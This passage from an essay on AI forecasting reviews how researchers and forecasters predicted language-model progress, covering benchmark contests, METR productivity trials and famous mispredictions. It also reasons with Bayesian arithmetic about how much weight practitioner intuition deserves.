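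They also warn that the answers may be partly "signaling", because people may reject a statement to distance themselves from the group they associate with it. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that before ChatGPT came out, he had brushed off the people who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence as a "completely crazy side" of the field.

### Old failures cited against new models

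A few months before the survey, Sam Bowman, one of its organisers, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that the field's attempts to avoid hype often went too far. He called it "underclaiming" when research papers make the best systems look less capable than they are.

Bowman's main example starts with a sound experiment on SQuAD, a reading test in which systems answer questions about a passage. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically added distracting text to the passages, which fooled many of the best systems but not people. Bowman compares the best of those systems with two later ones by their scores out of 100 on the original test and on the harder of two altered versions.

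| Model | Year | Original test | With distracting text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

The distraction lowered ReasoNet's score by 42 points and XLNet's by only 20. Yet an award-winning paper from 2020 cited the 2017 experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited work. A reader could easily have concluded that neural networks were still as fragile as they had been in 2017.

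Careful analysis takes time, which is part of the problem. In a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference, Bowman found none that examined a model newer than the summer of 2019. Half looked only at BERT, which scored slightly below chance on one set of Winograd schemas when it had few training examples. A newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Researchers routinely check that a new model can still do what the last one did, but they have less reason to retest what the last one failed at, so claims about those failures stay in the literature after they have stopped being true.

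Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it. The last point matters because some researchers build tests only from questions that a particular model gets wrong, so that model will score zero however good it is.

Bowman did not measure how common underclaiming was, and ten papers are a small sample. He also accepted that hype was a serious problem. In 2018 a prominent paper claimed that machine translation had reached human parity, and Bowman cites four later studies to support his view that it severely overstated the result. Researchers who dismissed that claim were right, but some made the mistake of continuing to use evidence from 2017 against models that came out years later.

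### Academic and industrial researchers

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*; 69% worked in universities and 31% in industry. The interviewees described a cycle in which a new method appears, researchers apply it to one task after another, and then they look for its flaws and for something new. Most of them regarded applying the method as low-status work.

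Many put scaling in that stage as well. One said it was "super simple" with the right hardware. A minority thought that scaling now produced surprising abilities and that their colleagues underestimated the engineering involved. How easy or dull a method is affects which results ambitious researchers follow, though it has no bearing on how well the method will work.

Academic researchers also had less contact with the best models. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's code, and researchers had to pay to use it. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the field "really frowned upon" studies that were mainly about GPT-3. Critics called such work "API science", after the interface customers use to reach the model. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen considered making another benchmark but came to see it as "product testing for free".

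These objections were reasonable, because nobody can properly reproduce an experiment on a product that its owner may change or withdraw. But they discouraged academics from studying the model that offered the best evidence of what was coming.

In the Metasurvey, 82% of academics thought that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of researchers in industry. Respondents who thought so were also more likely to think that the field focused too much on scale. The correlation was 0.43, the strongest between any two statements from different parts of the survey.

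Industry researchers did not all agree, however. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India compared the arrival of GPT-3 to riding a rocket to the moon, exciting but so fast that "you really had to look at all your navigation instruments".

### Professional self-interest

Language researchers had a lot to lose if one general model could do their work. Chris Callison-Burch told Quanta Magazine that trying GPT-3 gave him a "career-existential crisis". Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that when ChatGPT arrived, many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. Some researchers may not have wanted to believe this could happen.

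The suspicion is old. R. T. Beyer had tried correcting machine translations and found it as slow as translating from scratch. In a 1965 passage that ALPAC quotes, he joked that, as a translator, he did not yet believe he had to throw a monkey wrench into the machinery to keep his job.

The survey results fit this hypothesis, but other explanations fit them equally well. Academics may object to corporate influence on principle, and researchers in industry may have trusted scale more because they had seen more of its results. The accounts of distress date from after GPT-3, so they cannot show that fear caused the earlier doubts.

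Some evidence suggests that self-interest was not the main cause of doubt. Callison-Burch and Christopher Potts had built careers on older methods, and both changed their minds as soon as they tried GPT-3. Callison-Burch thought the crisis hit younger people harder because they did not have tenure, so if self-interest were the main cause, students should have been the most reluctant to see the transformer's importance. But in Ray Mooney's reading group, the students were more impressed than he was.

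Optimists had interests too. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google complained to Quanta Magazine about pretending to have a scientific conversation when some participants "have a stake in a company that's potentially worth $50 billion". The people who sold large models had a financial reason to praise scaling, and they were largely right about it. Testing the hypothesis properly would require dated forecasts from people with equal knowledge but different amounts to lose, and nobody seems to have collected any before GPT-3.

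## Whether forecasts improved after GPT-3

By 2021 both the GPT-3 paper and the scaling laws were public, so forecasters had good evidence that larger language models would keep improving. Their forecasts got better over the next few years, mostly when they wrote down numbers, studied past scores and looked only a year ahead. Even then, they usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests. They often overestimated how much AI would help people at work, or how quickly it would replace them.

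### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, held a contest through the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores models would have on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems, on which the record was then 6.9%. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that releasing MATH was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

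The contestants expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, and the record reached 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges they had considered 90% likely. Their forecasts were closer on the two vision benchmarks, slightly underestimating progress on videos and slightly overestimating it on pictures altered to fool the model.

The size of the error on MATH depended on an accident of timing. Google published its results for Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7% and the contestants' forecast would have been slightly too high. But timing doesn't explain the error in their forecast for June 2025, which was 52%. The record had already reached 94.8% by January 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy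 score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on a website where anyone can make forecasts.

In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) describes the several fairly simple steps that Minerva combined. Google gave a large language model extra training on mathematical papers and web pages, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Taking the most common answer added almost 17 points, while making the model nearly nine times as large added only 7.

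The contest paid only about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software sometimes stopped people from entering very wide ranges. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Its members had no such limits, and Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would have brought them to 85.1% after another year. Gains on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump, so he assumed 60% of the old pace and got 71%. He also got 71% by listing possible improvements to Minerva and estimating what each might add. He then allowed for the chance that nobody would make real progress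 and for his own habit of underestimating progress, and moved slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's higher forecast.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past pace continues | 85.1% | 81.9% | 10.0 points |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% | 9.7 points |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 82% | 3.9 points |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% | |

The 81.9% comes from adding 12 months of progress at 1.2 points a month, Steinhardt's estimate of the past rate, to the MMLU record of 67.5%. Extrapolation was as accurate as Steinhardt's forecast on MMLU, where scores had risen fairly steadily, but much less accurate on MATH, where one model accounted for almost all of the rise.

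*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranked the Metaculus crowd's forecasts slightly ahead of Steinhardt's own and put Hypermind's last. Steinhardt warned that this ranking rested on only two questions, and they were hardly independent. GPT-4 largely decided both, since it set the MMLU record and a version of it with extra training set the MATH record.

Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. A year earlier he had thought, based on hallway conversations, that they were even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. They did better once they had to give numbers and could win a little money for accuracy. He added that experts who volunteer for a forecasting contest may be more accurate than those who don't.

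### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed.

So far 38 of the questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

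| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The size of the gap depends on whether the four questions were independent. If they were, the experts gave the four results a combined probability of about 1 in 500, roughly 65 times the superforecasters' 1 in 32,000. But progress in language models drove all four results. If any system good enough for Olympiad gold would also have reached the three benchmark scores, only the Olympiad probabilities matter, and the experts' probability was less than 4 times the superforecasters'.

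The experts may also have been better informed. In the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have heard about Minerva before making their forecasts. By the final round, in about October, at least one participant was citing Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

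Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress on at least one technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median superforecaster expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. According to the institute, this was because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The comparison covers every subject in the tournament, so it does not show that the trend rule would have beaten the experts on AI.

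Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* provides a more direct test for language models. It fitted curves to the scores of models trained with less computation and used them to predict the scores of larger ones. Across a tenfold increase in computation, the predictions missed average scores on tests such as MMLU by about 6 percentage points. This is fairly accurate, but a forecaster would also have to know when someone would train the larger model. The method also needs some earlier scores, and in 2021 MATH had hardly any.

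### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include results from OpenAI's o3 model where it had raised the record.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
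| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021. On every benchmark, they were closer than an assumption of no change, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified, where they were too high. The predicted 88% may have been unattainable because of flaws that OpenAI later found in that benchmark. Epoch AI doubts that flawed questions held scores down, because models have collectively solved 87% of the problems. However, some models may have memorized those solutions.

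The same people did worse on other kinds of questions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

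They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions about one company's decisions are very weak evidence about their skill.

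The respondents were unusual. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and X, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this sooner did not make more accurate forecasts than the others. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, but the survey had no group of veterans for comparison.

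The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, provides a longer record. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. The predictions were self-graded and had no probabilities attached, so the 48% hit rate could mean poor judgment or just a preference for bold predictions.

### Forecasts for 2026

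The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, it asked about the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute).

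A reader pointed out that the test showing four years of expected progress in a few weeks had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the 14% forecast corresponds to about two. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had already solved three different ones. The experts were too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is too small to show by how much.

The panel did little better at forecasting time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours (Forecasting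 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and still underestimated AI progress in 2026. In January, the best model could complete five-hour tasks about half the time. The trend since 2019 implied that this task length would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. In February, METR estimated it at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

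Cotra had adjusted the trend in the right way, but by too little. The evidence for this was weak, though. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the test tasks were long enough to challenge the best models. Only 19 would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time.

Extrapolating time horizons would be risky even if they were measured exactly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes the easier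 range can make later progress look more certain than it is.

### Developers who expected AI to save them time

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew well, having worked on them for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

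The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then assigned by a simulated coin toss to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that other developers asked for afterwards.

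The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but it made the tasks take 19% longer. Even after finishing, they believed AI had shortened the tasks by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning who had read a description of the trial predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Chris Jermaine and his colleagues made the opposite error in 2020. The developers knew the work thoroughly, but they could not tell from experience whether a tool had saved them time. The outside experts made a bigger mistake, though they were all answering the same question.

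The trial was small, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the true slowdown could have been trivial. The developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. AI might also have helped more on a small new project than on a huge one whose code they knew well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

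METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and this time AI shortened their tasks by an estimated 18% (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). AI shortened the new developers' tasks by an estimated 4% (15% faster to 9% slower).

But by then many developers did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data could not show by how much.

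In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to make the same training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helped.

### Radiologists, cars and AI-written code

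In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton made one of the best-known overoptimistic forecasts. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", then added that it might take ten.

Hinton was right about some tasks. In 2020 Google researchers reported in Nature that their program had beaten six radiologists at spotting breast cancer in X-rays. But radiologists read many kinds of scan and do other work too, and no program could do the whole job by 2021. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025, so his advice to stop training them was bad whether he meant the whole job or only reading scans. He told the New York Times that year that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

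Engineers who built self-driving cars were also too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his elder son, who would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, didn't get one. That was a goal rather than a forecast, and the team missed it. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

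Elon Musk made more definite forecasts. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the following year, but in 2020 it had none. He later said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The review *2025 in AI predictions* rates this forecast as mostly false, though it notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

The same review lists someone who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025, but no o-series model did.

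In March 2025 Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He did not say whose code he meant, but if he meant all code, he was wrong. In February 2026 METR cited a figure of about 4% for the share of code changes on GitHub that came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That figure leaves out other AI tools, but they would have had to write nearly all the rest for his forecast to be right.

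If he meant Anthropic's own code, he was about right. In October 2025, a month after his six-month deadline, he said that AI was writing 90% of it. Anthropic's securities filing puts the figure at over 90% for September 2026. His prediction of "essentially all" is harder to score, partly because he said only that it might happen.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in January 2025 that AI would probably be able to work as "a sort of mid-level engineer" that year. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had tested could complete software tasks that take people five hours about half the time. Mid-level engineers routinely handle much longer projects, so Zuckerberg's forecast was probably too early, though its wording is too vague to be sure.

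These examples are no more representative than the sceptical quotations from before 2020. Hinton and Urmson had deep technical experience, while Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg ran companies that could gain from high expectations. The examples show that experience does not always make people too cautious, but they can't be used to estimate how often it makes people too bold.

### Who has changed their mind

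The expert panel has revised its views only slightly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a scale of technologies with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel still expects artificial general intelligence to be far off. It defined this as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters also gave an earlier date than the experts for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, 2028 rather than 2030, although they had been the more cautious group in 2022.

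People who already expected rapid progress have had less to revise. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will replace human programmers at the leading companies, made its dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Cotra found it hard to score even her own forecasts. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In the summer she decided that this was clearly wrong, but when she checked, the outcome was more ambiguous than she had assumed (*Hurtling through 2026*).

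Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed his mind much more. Epoch AI quotes his earlier view that models were becoming impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but useful at the slower rate sceptics predicted. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

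A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But a computer can check many mathematical answers, which makes it easy to reward a model for getting them right. Choosing a good research question is harder to reward, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended work to METR's tests. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

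Some critics think forecasters now trust benchmarks too much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If those comparisons are fair, a forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still badly overestimate what AI can do at work.

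Ege Erdil, a researcher who had argued that transformative AI was decades away, still expects it later than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

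The two men disagree less than their headline dates suggest, because Erdil gives a 20% chance to the kind of future Patel forecasts. They also answered slightly different questions. If no AI matches the best AI researchers by the end of 2028, Patel's forecast will have been wrong. Erdil's 20% is compatible with either outcome, so a single result will be little evidence of whether he chose the right number.

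## How much weight to give practitioner intuition

Patel and Erdil will not know for years which of them was closer. Anyone who has to plan before then must decide how much weight to give an experienced person's sense of how hard a problem is. Psychologists have studied a similar question in firefighters, nurses and stockbrokers, and found that the kind of experience matters more than the number of years.

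### What experience can teach

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to map their disagreement about experts and found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure afterward.

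The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that people develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns and where they get enough practice and feedback to learn those patterns. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders have no such signs to learn from, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

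Long-range political forecasting lacks the regularity that reliable intuition requires. In a long study, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century doctor had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. ALPAC's 1966 report on machine translation created a milder version of this problem. It ended most American funding, and the slow progress that followed seemed to prove it right.

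An engineer who gives a coding tool 20 tasks a day sees about 4,000 results a year, most of them within minutes. In a 40-year career, the same engineer could make only four ten-year forecasts one after another, and the tools each forecast was based on would be long out of use by the time its result was known.

The computer scientist Bill Gasarch published a record of this kind in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026). He reviews his forecasts of when the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how well fast programs can approximate the best solutions to many problems, would be proved. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI had a proof within months. Three forecasts in twenty years are too few for anyone to learn to forecast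 better.

Test scores and prediction errors in AI often follow smooth curves for years, which makes AI more regular than politics in this respect. Tetlock's result therefore doesn't rule out every long forecast about AI. But nobody can see those curves just by using a tool. Someone has to put many results in order, as Sam Bowman did when he checked leaderboard entries.

An engineer's confidence is weak evidence that their intuition is right. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, regardless of its quality, so people become overconfident when weak evidence is repetitive. An engineer who has watched one model fail a thousand times has learned a lot about that model but little about its successors.

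### Four questions that sound like one

Experts are often good at one part of their job and poor at another. James Shanteau's review of professions listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among people with real expertise and among those without it. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm.

People ask practitioners at least four different questions about AI, often at once: what fails today, what the next version will do, what real work requires, and when a capability will arrive, whatever the method.

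Practitioners deserve the most trust about what fails today. Reiter's count of 20 errors per basketball report and PlinyCompute's limit of 60 lines described systems that their critics knew well. The main risk is that people repeat such facts after the systems have changed, so a listener should ask which model failed and when. Practitioners are less reliable about how much time a tool saves them. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A developer normally does each task only once, so they don't find out how long it would have taken the other way.

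Forecasts about the next version deserve moderate trust, because new models come out every few months and give practitioners some feedback. One-year forecasts have been fairly good when people wrote down numbers and studied past scores. The panellist who spoke about Winograd schemas was right over two years, but would have been wrong over three. Most of the forecasts that missed on test scores were too low, so forecasters should extend the top of their range.

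Practitioners' biggest advantage over outsiders is knowing what real work requires. Reiter knew how few errors his company's customers would accept. Radiologists could have told Geoffrey Hinton that their job involves more than reading scans. This knowledge also stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular model, because the demands of a job usually change more slowly than the software does. But practitioners can't use it to predict when software will meet those demands. Reiter could say how far errors had to fall without knowing whether that would take two years or twenty.

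Practitioners deserve the least trust when they predict how soon a capability will arrive, because it may come from a method nobody has invented yet. Chris Jermaine predicted "decades", but it took one leading company about six years. Hinton and Chris Urmson, who were just as close to their own systems, expected things too early. Practitioners' forecasts still deserve some weight, since the researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the overall pace.

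In one interview with Communications of the ACM, Jermaine described what program synthesis could not yet do and predicted how long full automation would take. A reader in 2020 should have accepted the description and treated the prediction as weak evidence. It is easy to give such predictions too much weight, because an expert who is clearly right about the present also sounds authoritative about the future.

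### What "decades away" is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak practitioner intuition can be as evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, then hears a practitioner say it is decades away. Suppose also that practitioners say this 70% of the time when a capability is less than ten years off, and 90% of the time when it is not. The forecaster's estimate should then fall only from 30% to 25%.

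Imagine 100 such capabilities. Thirty arrive within ten years, and practitioners call 21 of them decades away. Seventy take longer, and practitioners say the same about 63 of those. They have said "decades" 84 times in all, and in 21 of those cases the capability arrived within ten years:

$$\frac{0.3\times0.7}{0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.9}=\frac{0.21}{0.84}=0.25$$

A practitioner saying "decades" lowers the forecaster's probability only from 30% to 25%. Practitioners are right in 75% of the cases where they say it, compared with 70% for someone who says it every time.

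The weight to give practitioners' intuition depends on how differently they speak when a capability is close and when it is far off. The table keeps the 90% fixed and varies how often they say "decades" when the capability is close.

| How often they say "decades" when it is under ten years off | Chance of arrival within ten years after hearing it |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 30% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 40% | 16% |
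| 20% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% |

The judgment of a practitioner in the bottom row should nearly settle the question, while that of one in the top row adds nothing. To place someone in a row, a forecaster needs that person's earlier dated answers to similar questions, including forgotten ones.

A habitual sceptic's opinion is more informative when it isn't sceptical. With the original numbers, practitioners decline to say "decades" about 9 of the 30 capabilities that are close and 7 of the 70 that are not. When a practitioner declines, the probability that the capability is close therefore rises from 30% to 9/16, or 56%. Christopher Potts's reaction to GPT-3 was this kind of evidence, because he had expected to expose it as a party trick.

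### Ten experts with the same tool

One practitioner's answer of "decades" lowers the forecaster's probability that the capability is close from 30% to 25%. If ten practitioners judged independently and all said "decades," the probability would fall to about 3%, which would nearly settle the question. The chance of all ten giving that answer would be 0.7^10, or about 3%, if the capability is close and 0.9^10, or about 35%, if it is not.

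Language researchers in 2016 had mostly used the same recurrent networks, read the same papers and seen the same kinds of nonsense output, so they could make the same mistake without copying one another.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ten experts are all in effect repeating one judgment, and a 50% chance that they are independent. The probability of hearing "decades" from all ten is then

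$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.7^{10}\approx0.364$$

if the capability is close and

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.9^{10}\approx0.624$$

if it is not. The forecaster ends up at 20%, much nearer to the 25% from one expert than to the 3% from ten independent ones. Complete agreement should itself raise the suspicion of a common source, because ten independent experts would agree only about a third of the time even if the capability really was far away.

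Averaging hundreds of survey answers cancels out individual errors but not an error everyone shares. A forecaster would learn more from one person who had used a different method, or seen a much larger model, than from another hundred who had used the same method.

A trend in past results can supply some of that different evidence, but averaging it with the experts' date is a bad way to combine them. If the trend points to three years and the experts say thirty, the average is sixteen and a half, which neither side believes. It is better to keep both possibilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the trend will continue, which would give the capability a 70% chance of arriving within five years. If the trend stalls, the chance is 10%. The combined forecast is

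$$0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.1=0.46$$

Practitioners can improve each part of this calculation. They may know that the benchmark is broken, or that a job needs a far higher score than the benchmark's designers assumed. A specific reason to expect a stall, such as a shortage of data, should lower the 60% much more than the mere fact that an expert can't see how to do something.

### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

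In late 2026 two leading theorists gave opposite answers to a question, and nobody can yet tell which of them is right. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Lance Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. Most researchers believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

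On 25 November 2026, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far", and that he felt this in his bones for the first time. On 3 December, Fortnow repeated an old prediction in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity): "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

Fortnow and Scott Aaronson are both complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for computers, and they agree on more than this suggests. Fortnow is sure that P and NP differ. Aaronson put his confidence that they do at 96%. It had dropped from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted a related hypothesis, then risen after they proved another (Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Asked when a proof might come, he wrote in the same post, "Who the hell knows?" A day later he gave a different answer, based on gut feeling.

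Fortnow's main reason is that there are no good approaches. A proof has to show that every possible fast algorithm fails, including very strange ones, and he compares using language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together on a trip to the moon. His description of the known methods deserves a lot of trust. Varun Kanade of Oxford also thinks P versus NP needs new methods, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

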